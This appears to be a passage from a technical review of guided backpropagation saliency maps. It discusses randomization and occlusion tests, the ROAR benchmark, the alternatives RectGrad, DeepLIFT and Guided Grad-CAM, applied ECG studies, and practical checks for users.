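Binder and colleagues connect activations to maps through a monotonicity property. If two inputs both raise a unit's output and have no other connections, the one that contributes more must get at least as large a score. They prove that gradient times input, Shapley values and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation have this property. Guided backpropagation lacks it because it does not multiply by the activation. For example, inputs of 5 and 1 with weights of 1 and 2 contribute 5 and 2 to the unit, but the guided rule sends them signals in the ratio 1 to 2. Zheng and colleagues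 reach a similar conclusion through their alignment account, without using this property.

Networks with skip connections raise a further problem for step 2. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single convolutional layer in ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained strongly correlated with their original values because most of the signal bypassed the random layer. An accurate map should hardly change in that case. Their formal version of this argument splits the network's output into a random part and a constant part, and assumes that the map of the sum is the sum of the two maps. Guided backpropagation does not satisfy this assumption either, but the logits remain correlated whichever saliency method is used, so randomizing one layer inside a residual block is still a weak test.

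Critics can accept these arguments and still object. If they are right, an accurate map will keep some resemblance to the original after randomization, but guided maps stayed identical when only the last dense layer of VGG-16 was randomized. No skip connection bypasses that layer, so randomizing it removes everything the network learned about classes from the class scores.

Critics can also compare a network's guided maps for different classes. This leaves every weight and activation unchanged, so objections about implausible random networks do not apply. The maps hardly change, even between the highest- and lowest-scoring classes. Strong activations may well matter to both classes, but they can raise one score and lower the other, and the backward mask removes much of that difference.

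### Revised versions of the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two new versions of the randomization test to address three criticisms: that scaling maps by their smallest and largest values distorts comparisons between methods, that top-down randomization leaves too much of the network intact, and that SSIM gives noisy maps better scores.

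The smooth version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing it with the map from the randomized network. It also randomizes the network starting from the layers nearest the image. If noise had made gradient maps look more sensitive to the weights than they are, averaging should make them look less sensitive. Their SSIM did rise strongly, while the scores of guided backpropagation and the $z^+$ rule barely changed.

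However, the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for about a tenth of the gap. Hedström and colleagues also note that noisiness is arguably a real property of a method, so removing it before the test may misrepresent how the method behaves in practice.

The efficient version drops similarity measures altogether. It randomizes the whole network and calculates how much more complex the map becomes:

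$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $e$ and $\hat e$ are the maps before and after, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the map's values. Entropy is low when most pixels share a few values and high when the values are spread out. An accurate map should become less orderly when the network does. By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 ranking.

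The reversal is weaker evidence for guided backpropagation than it appears, because a histogram ignores where the values are. The four-pixel map $(0, 0, 0, 1)$ has an entropy of 0.56. If randomization turns it into $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, the bright pixel moves to the other end, but the entropy stays the same and the method scores 0. If the map becomes $(0, 0.1, 0.2, 1)$, with each value in its own bin, the entropy rises to 1.39 and the method scores about 1.5, although the brightest pixel has not moved.

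Image recovery could produce this kind of rise. Guided backpropagation may score well because its map shows more of the background once the learned weights are gone, which spreads out values that had been close to zero. Gradient maps are noisy with or without the learned weights, which leaves less room for an increase.

Hedström and colleagues also tested the tests, by checking whether each gave stable results under small disturbances and different results under large ones. A perfect test would score 1. For a set of methods that included the gradient and guided backpropagation, the results on ImageNet were:

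| Network | Original test | Smooth version | Efficient version |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.637 | 0.688 | 0.630 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.673 | 0.678 | 0.646 |

The efficient version, which favours guided backpropagation, was no more reliable here than the original, though it did better on the digit and clothing datasets.

Randomizing the network changed the output of all ten methods to some extent, so Hedström and colleagues say that all of them pass the test if it is treated as a yes-or-no check. This agrees with the corrected results for guided backpropagation. Bottom-up and complete randomization both replace the early filters, which the map is known to depend on. Neither version of the test therefore challenges step 3, which concerns the later layers.

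### What happens when the highlighted pixels are removed

Occlusion tests change the image and keep the model's weights fixed. Binder and colleagues used the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. For each saliency method, they found the 30 square patches with the highest average scores and replaced them one by one with the same patches from a blurred copy of the image. The patches were 8 or 15 pixels wide, so together they covered at most about 13% of a standard 224-by-224 image. The class probability fell substantially faster when patches were chosen using guided backpropagation than when they were chosen using the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. Only the results for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are relevant here, because the third network, EfficientNet-B0, has no ReLUs.

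The trained network evidently relies on the regions that guided backpropagation highlights. But blurring an eye or a wing removes much more detail than blurring a patch of clear sky, so any map that ranks detailed regions highly has an advantage in this test, even if it doesn't use the model. An edge detector would therefore have been a valuable control. Zheng and colleagues attribute the good occlusion results to the maps' alignment with the input, which also makes the maps insensitive to random weights.

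Another weakness of occlusion is that the network was not trained on such damaged images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the drop was therefore due to the unfamiliar appearance of the images rather than missing information.

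Their benchmark, ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), therefore retrains the network after every removal. It ranks the pixels of each training and test image with a saliency method, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trains five networks from scratch. A larger drop in accuracy means the method was better at finding the informative pixels. Hooker and colleagues used ImageNet, Birdsnap (images of birds) and Food101 (images of food).

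Guided backpropagation, the gradient and integrated gradients all did worse than random removal on every dataset and at every level. They were also no better than a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector. All three had appeared to work when the model was not retrained.

Smaller experiments on CIFAR-10 support the same conclusion. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed based on guided backpropagation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found that guided backpropagation and RectGrad, a stricter related method, scored similarly, and that Grad-CAM was significantly better at finding important features.

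Part of the poor ROAR result comes from how the benchmark handled the sign of the scores. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking the pixels, guided backpropagation and the other two methods did slightly better than random. Squaring changes a ranking only if some scores are negative, so the original ranking must have put strongly negative pixels last.

### Why occlusion and retraining disagree

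*GANMEX* (2020) points out that occlusion measures one particular model, while ROAR measures a series of retrained ones and so indicates which features are important in the dataset. Suppose two pixels always have the same value, either of them reveals the label, and a network uses only the first. The correct map for this network is $(1, 0)$. Covering the first pixel ruins the network's predictions, but a network retrained without it will use the second pixel and be just as accurate. The correct map would therefore do as well as possible in the occlusion test and as badly as possible in ROAR.

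Photographs contain a lot of this redundancy because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and it is partly why they measure several levels of removal.

Removing pixels can also add information. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. This could hurt guided backpropagation in particular, because its maps trace outlines, and replacing the highest-ranked pixels with a uniform colour may draw the object's outline into the picture. Random removal leaves no outline, which might help explain how a method can do worse than chance.

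The shape of the removed area matters even more. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed either scattered random pixels or a single random rectangle from pictures of birds in the CUB-200 collection. Neither choice uses any information about the model. After retraining, the accuracies were:

| Share of the image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
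| Scattered pixels | 76% | 73% | 71% | 68% | 62% |
| One rectangle | 66% | 44% | 28% | 17% | 5% |

A network can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours but not a missing head, which biases ROAR against fine-grained maps. Song and colleagues blurred saliency maps before running ROAR. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also helped in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a later benchmark meant to reduce such distortions. Their experiments did not include guided backpropagation, but its fine lines are the kind of detail this bias penalises. The occlusion test by Binder and colleagues removed square patches of the same size for every method, so it did not penalise fine-grained maps in this way.

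The same bias complicates the most favourable ROAR result for guided backpropagation. Hooker and colleagues made maps of 15 noisy copies of each image and combined them by averaging the squared scores or by taking their variance. With either procedure, all three methods went from worse than random to far better than random, and the versions built on guided backpropagation did best on Birdsnap. However, these versions tended to remove whole objects, and removing a compact area is itself an advantage in this test.

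Neither test settles whether the maps explain a decision between classes. An accurate map can score poorly on ROAR, and a map that marks the object regardless of the class can score well on occlusion. A more direct test would remove the pixels highlighted for one class and check whether that class's score falls more than another's. Shrikumar and colleagues came close to this when they erased parts of an 8 to turn it into a 3, and guided backpropagation did poorly.

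### Three answers and what they predict

There are three main views of what a guided map reflects. The first is that it depends only on the architecture and the image, like the output of an edge detector. The second is that it shows the image as the trained early filters respond to it. Zheng and colleagues hold the third view, that the map shows the input information the model uses for its decision. The table lists what each view predicts if only one thing changes, alongside the observed result.

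| What changes | Architecture and image | Early filters and image | Information the model uses | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early weights | No change | Large change | Change, because the network extracts different features | Visible change |
| Later weights | No change | No change | Little change, if alignment survives | Little or no change |
| Class | No change | No change | Change, if the classes use different information | Little change in pattern |
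| Architecture | Change | Change, if it affects how the filters cover the image | Change, if the new network uses different features | Random convolutional networks show the image clearly, dense ones do not |

The case in the last row is the hardest to test because weights trained in one architecture do not fit another. Random networks allow a cleaner comparison, but they cannot show which features a trained network uses.

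The early weights affect the map, which rules out the architecture-and-image view for trained networks. The row on classes is hard to reconcile with Zheng and colleagues' view. If the map showed the information behind a particular decision, the maps for "dog" and "cat" should differ in a photograph of both. But their mechanism predicts similar maps, because alignment pulls the maps for all classes towards the same input. Their view fits the evidence better if "the information the model uses" means the features the network extracts from the image, whichever class they support.

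Early filters explain more of the results, but they are not enough either. In VGG-16, the background kept disappearing from the map as Nie and colleagues loaded more trained layers, up to the start of the last convolutional block. Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs also show that later layers matter. Edge filters should respond to a baboon as readily as to a cup of coffee, so something beyond the earliest layers must have removed the baboon from the map. Randomizing the fine-tuned ResNet18 one layer at a time would show where this happens. If the baboon returned only when the last convolutional layers were randomized, step 3 would need an exception for tasks in which a network learns to ignore part of the image.

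## Changing the rule, and using the maps in practice

If the backward mask makes guided maps alike for every class, rules that keep negative signals should restore the differences between classes. The ordinary gradient is the cleanest test because it differs from guided backpropagation only in lacking that mask, and its maps change much more with the class. A rule that discards negative signals should lose sensitivity, and SplitLRP, a relevance method that works with non-negative weights, is consistent with this. When *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of VGG16, the rank correlation between the SplitLRP maps before and after was about 1.00.

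### RectGrad: a threshold above zero

RectGrad passes a signal $R$ through a ReLU only if its product with the unit's activation $a$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathbf{1}[aR > \tau]\,R .$$

At $\tau = 0$ this is the guided rule, because $aR$ is positive only where both masks equal 1. RectGrad then multiplies the finished map by the image and drops negative values, so its result exactly matches the guided backpropagation map once that map is processed the same way.

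In the four-unit network used earlier to compare the three rules, the image $(2, 1)$ produced activations of 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the arriving signals were 1, −2, 1 and 3. Multiplying each unit's activation by its arriving signal gives 2, −2, 1 and 0.

| Threshold | Units that pass | Signal at the pixels | RectGrad map |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1, 3, 4 | (−1, 2) | (0, 2) |
| 0 | 1, 3 | (2, −1) | (4, 0) |
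| 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |

In practice $\tau$ is a percentile $q$ of the products in each layer. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* found the maps incomprehensible at $q = 0$. The first row suggests a reason. The threshold is then the lowest product, which is usually negative, so a unit that is off passes because its product is zero. From about $q = 20$ to $q = 80$ the threshold is close to zero, because most units are off, and the maps resemble those from guided backpropagation. Above $q = 80$ they become sparser. For a cabbage butterfly, the map at $q$ between 80 and 90 still included nearby flowers or grass, while above 95 it mostly showed the spots on the wing.

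The paper says that RectGrad overcomes the insensitivity to class, partly because its products are not Gaussian, so the proof about image recovery does not cover it. But the cause of the insensitivity remains, because RectGrad with a threshold of zero or more still discards every negative signal and favours the units that match the image best. In the earlier example with eight filters, the guided maps for classes A and B had a cosine of 0.82. With a threshold of 0.5, only the filters at 0 and 45 degrees can pass a signal. Class A keeps the first and class B keeps both, so the cosine between the two classes' signals rises to 0.92, and B's signal points exactly along the input.

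The experimental support comes from adversarial images, where some RectGrad maps changed greatly after an attack and others hardly changed. A hard threshold can also switch units on or off after a tiny change to the image, so swapping the logit would have been a better test.

There is stronger evidence that RectGrad is better at finding relevant pixels. In one of the paper's CIFAR-10 tests, the pixels that each method ranked lowest were replaced and the network was retrained. RectGrad scored 0.338, guided backpropagation 0.427 and a random ranking 0.444, where lower is better. When the highest-ranked pixels were replaced instead, the scores differed little (0.539, 0.550 and 0.556). But RectGrad's maps are sparser, lose much of the object's outline and tend to look rough.

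### DeepLIFT: keeping both signs

DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues' method, explains how the output differs from its value on a reference input, such as a black image. If a ReLU's input differs from its reference value by $\Delta x$ and its output by $\Delta y$, the Rescale rule multiplies the backward signal by $\Delta y / \Delta x$ instead of the slope. A unit that is now off but was on for the reference can therefore still pass a signal, and the multiplier is the same whether that signal is positive or negative.

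A second rule, RevealCancel, treats the positive and negative parts of the change separately. For a ReLU $f$ with reference input $x^0$, the positive part of the output change is

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^- + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^-)\big].$$

This averages the effect of the positive part before and after the negative part is added. The formula for $\Delta y^-$ swaps the two.

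Take again the network that computes the smaller of two inputs as $i_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2)$, with $i_1 = 5$, $i_2 = 2$ and a reference of zero. The ReLU's input has a positive part of 5 and a negative part of −2, so

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12(5 - 0) + \tfrac12(3 - 0) = 4, \qquad \Delta y^- = \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(3 - 5) = -1 .$$

The first input gets $5 - 4 = 1$ and the second gets $-(-1) = 1$, which add up to the output of 2. The Rescale rule gives all the credit to $i_2$, and guided backpropagation gives it all to $i_1$.

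The positive and negative parts mix as they move through the network. A positive change multiplied by a negative weight becomes a negative contribution in the next layer, so evidence against a class can cancel evidence for it. Guided backpropagation lacks this mixing. In the convergence tests by Sixt and colleagues, DeepLIFT was the only method whose maps still depended on the later layers. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the backward mask, though, because DeepLIFT also changes the slope and adds a reference.

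DeepLIFT's maps are harder to read. A pixel equal to its reference always scores zero, so with a black reference, a cat's black fur scores zero. The choice of rule also needs tuning. RevealCancel worked best throughout the digit network, but on DNA sequences the scores were less noisy with Rescale in the convolutional layers. On photographs, *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* found that DeepLIFT highlighted similar features in images of the same class but also marked the background.

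### Subtracting what the classes share

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore suggest subtracting the average contributions over all classes from each class's contributions, which leaves only what distinguishes that class from the rest.

*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) applies a similar idea to layer-wise relevance propagation. It compares a map for the target class with a map for the other classes, which is made by spreading the target's score evenly over those classes. Both maps are non-zero at almost the same pixels and strongest on prominent edges, so the useful information is where the target's map is higher. Gu and Tresp apply this approach to guided backpropagation in their enhanced guided maps.

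The subtraction can also come before the backward pass, by starting from a probability instead of a logit. If two classes share nearly all the probability, the derivative of the softmax reduces to

$$\frac{\partial P_1}{\partial x} \approx P_1 P_2 \left(\frac{\partial S_1}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial S_2}{\partial x}\right),$$

and the derivative of $P_2$ is the same with its sign reversed. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) observed almost complementary maps for two classes when it did this with Grad-CAM and two related methods.

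This helps very little with guided backpropagation. The two starting signals are exact opposites, and the first backward mask keeps only the positive part of each, so they have no units in common and their cosine is 0. The masks after that make the signals more similar, as before. Under the earlier random-weight calculation for two unrelated classes, contrast at the start delays the convergence by a single layer.

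*CASE* (2025) contrasts classes at a convolutional layer, using ordinary gradients. It takes the gradient of the target class and removes the component that points along the average gradient of the contrast classes. If the target's gradient is $(3, 1)$ and the average is $(1, 1)$, the shared component is $(2, 2)$ and $(1, -1)$ remains. CASE uses this remainder to weight the layer's activation maps, then enlarges the result to image size. It can separate two kinds of shark by discounting the marine features they share, but the resulting map has only the resolution of that layer and changes with the choice of contrast classes.

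### Guided Grad-CAM: a class-specific region with shared detail

Grad-CAM weights the feature maps $F_j$ of the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the chosen logit over each map, adds them up and keeps the positive part:

$$C_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{c,j} F_j\Big), \qquad \alpha_{c,j} = \text{average of } \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial F_j} \text{ over positions.}$$

The weights keep their signs, so the map can differ greatly between classes. In a typical photograph classifier it is also coarse. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges it and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided map $G_c$. For two pixels $p$ and $q$, the product $M_c$ satisfies

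$$\frac{M_c(p)}{M_c(q)} = \frac{G_c(p)}{G_c(q)} \cdot \frac{C_c(p)}{C_c(q)} .$$

If the pixels are close together, the last fraction is near 1 because the enlarged map varies slowly. The other fraction barely depends on the class. The detail within a region is therefore nearly the same for every class that highlights it.

Suppose an image has two pixels on a dog and two on a cat, and the guided map is the same for both classes:

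| | Dog, pixel 1 | Dog, pixel 2 | Cat, pixel 1 | Cat, pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided map, either class | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Grad-CAM for "dog" | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Grad-CAM for "cat" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product for "dog" | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Product for "cat" | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2 | 6 |

The products have a cosine similarity of only 0.22, so Guided Grad-CAM would pass a test that compares whole maps. But in both products, the first dog pixel is four times as bright as the second. The Grad-CAM maps for "husky" and another breed may both cover the same dog, and the sharp lines inside it can't explain why the network chose "husky" over the other breed. Shrikumar and colleagues also object that the product inherits guided backpropagation's loss of negative signals. Showing the Grad-CAM map next to the product lets a reader see how much of the picture is specific to the class.

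### Applied studies from 2025 and 2026

Attribution research has largely turned to methods that cover parts of an image and measure the effect. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* that methods that search over these covered images score highest on the standard tests. They object that gradient-based methods, in which they include guided backpropagation, do not directly measure causal effects. Guided backpropagation remains common in applied work, particularly on medical signals, where it runs quickly and gives a value for every input.

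Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals*, applied guided backpropagation to a heart condition in which an extra pathway carries signals between the upper and lower chambers. Their network predicts from an electrocardiogram (ECG) which of 24 regions contains the pathway. They trained and tested it on 8,842 ECGs simulated with a computer model of one healthy person's heart, and it was right 95.03% of the time. The network treats the 12 leads and 200 time steps as an image and has three convolutional layers with ReLUs, followed by an average over all positions and a dense layer.

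Ragonesi and colleagues compared guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and the product of the two on correctly classified test recordings. All three highlighted the QRS complex, the large spike of a heartbeat, and the delta wave, a slurred start to the spike that is typical of the syndrome. Guided backpropagation singled out particular leads more than Grad-CAM did, and the researchers judged the product the most precise. They added up the product's absolute values and ranked lead V2 as the most important, followed by aVF, V1 and aVL. They took the match with known physiology as validation of the network's reasoning.

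The main text reports no comparison between logits and no test with random weights. Both would have been useful because the recordings had been cut to the part containing the QRS complex, so the maps could hardly have highlighted anything else. An earlier study of the same simulated data had also found that V2 varied most with the pathway's position. The network may therefore use V2, but a map that mainly follows the signal's shape might favour the same lead. Ragonesi and colleagues caution that V2's rank may depend on the one heart and electrode placement they simulated.

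One objection is weaker for this network because its convolutions do not shrink the recording. Grad-CAM therefore has a value for every lead and time step, and its product with guided backpropagation can contain class-specific detail. Recomputing the ranking of leads with random weights in the last layer would show how much the ranking depends on what the network learned about the 24 regions.

In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) did run a control that randomized the weights. They trained 90 networks, ten for each of nine diagnoses, on 873,710 ECGs from a hospital archive and compared 12 saliency methods. For one network that detects atrial fibrillation, they randomized the layers from the output down and correlated each new map with the original. The correlation fell within the first three steps for every method. It fell more slowly for guided backpropagation,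 the gradient and SmoothGrad than for the rest, and for these three it stayed above zero even when the whole network was random.

This failure is milder than the one guided maps show on photographs, and the gradient shares it, so it cannot be due to the backward mask alone. The result also comes from one network. Each network made a single yes-or-no diagnosis, so there were no rival diagnoses to compare. Another reason for caution is that, in the study's other tests, Guided Grad-CAM maps from networks that differed only in their random starting weights had an average correlation of 0.29, the lowest of the 12 methods.

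Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, changed the image instead of the weights. They fine-tuned AlexNet to detect whether 12 of 256 small striped patches line up to form a curve. For each image with a curve, they made a second version with every patch in the same place but the 12 patches turned at random. An edge detector should respond about equally to both images, since each patch has the same stripes whichever way it is turned, but the guided maps put more weight on the 12 patches when they were aligned.

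They also compared networks that read out the answer at different depths. A readout from the second convolutional layer was 59.6% accurate, and its map showed little or no concentration on the curve. A readout after the last convolutional layer was 91.5% accurate, and its map followed the curve. In a separate test that did not depend on the maps, they shifted the patches sideways by up to 8 pixels, which breaks the curve but keeps neighbouring patches close and similarly oriented. The network's accuracy was then near chance. They wanted to know which parts of the image the trained network responds to, and guided backpropagation is better suited to that than to explaining a choice between classes.

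### Checks on one's own network

Anyone who uses a guided map to explain a prediction can test the map in a few minutes, after checking that the software has changed the backward step at every ReLU.

The first check is to recompute the map for a different class's logit and compare the two maps. A photograph of two dissimilar objects that the network recognizes works best. The raw maps should be checked for blanks before they are compared. When *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) measured the distance between two classes' maps, another method, deep Taylor decomposition, produced either identical maps or maps that were far apart because one was entirely zero. An average distance can hide both of these results.

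The second check is to randomize the last layer, then the layers below it. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares maps by the rank correlation of absolute values and by the directions of their edges, and leaves out SSIM. A correlation still needs a point of comparison. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop diseases, randomizing the classifier reduced the correlation to 0.39 for Grad-CAM but only to 0.75 for SmoothGrad. The correlation for SmoothGrad fell to 0.32 only when earlier blocks were also randomized, and the study concluded that much of its map came from simple image structure.

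Whether 0.39 is low depends on how similar unrelated maps are. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* therefore compares each correlation with two reference values. The floor is the agreement with the map of a different image of the same class. The ceiling is the agreement between maps from two halves of a set of 25 trained output layers. A map that stays near the ceiling after randomization does not depend on the weights that were replaced.

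A comparison with an edge detector comes last because it is weak evidence on its own. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) describes a method whose maps can look like edge drawings. But when the network's weights were fully randomized, the new maps had a correlation of only 0.28 with the originals, and the highlighted regions overlapped by 4%.

| Check | If the maps are nearly the same | If they differ |
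|---|---|---|
| Swap the logit | The map cannot explain why the network chose this class over the other | The class affects the pattern, though perhaps only through noise |
| Randomize the last layer | The map does not show how the network turns features into a class score | The map depends on the last layer |
| Randomize every layer | The image and architecture are enough to produce the map | Some learned weights matter, perhaps only those of the early filters |
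| Compare with an edge detector | Edges may account for the picture, and the randomization results must decide whether the model matters | The map is more than an edge drawing, but may still ignore the class |

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that a method can pass the randomization tests and still be useless for the user's task. To claim that the highlighted pixels favour one class over another, a user has to change them and compare the effect on both scores. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, group guided backpropagation with methods used to explain why a model predicted "husky", rather than why it predicted "husky" instead of "Shih-tzu". To test explanations of the second kind, they black out the highest-ranked 10% of pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and track the gap between the two classes' probabilities. A user can repeat this with pixels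 ranked by an edge detector. If the gap changes just as much, the guided map reveals no more about the choice between the classes than the edges alone do.
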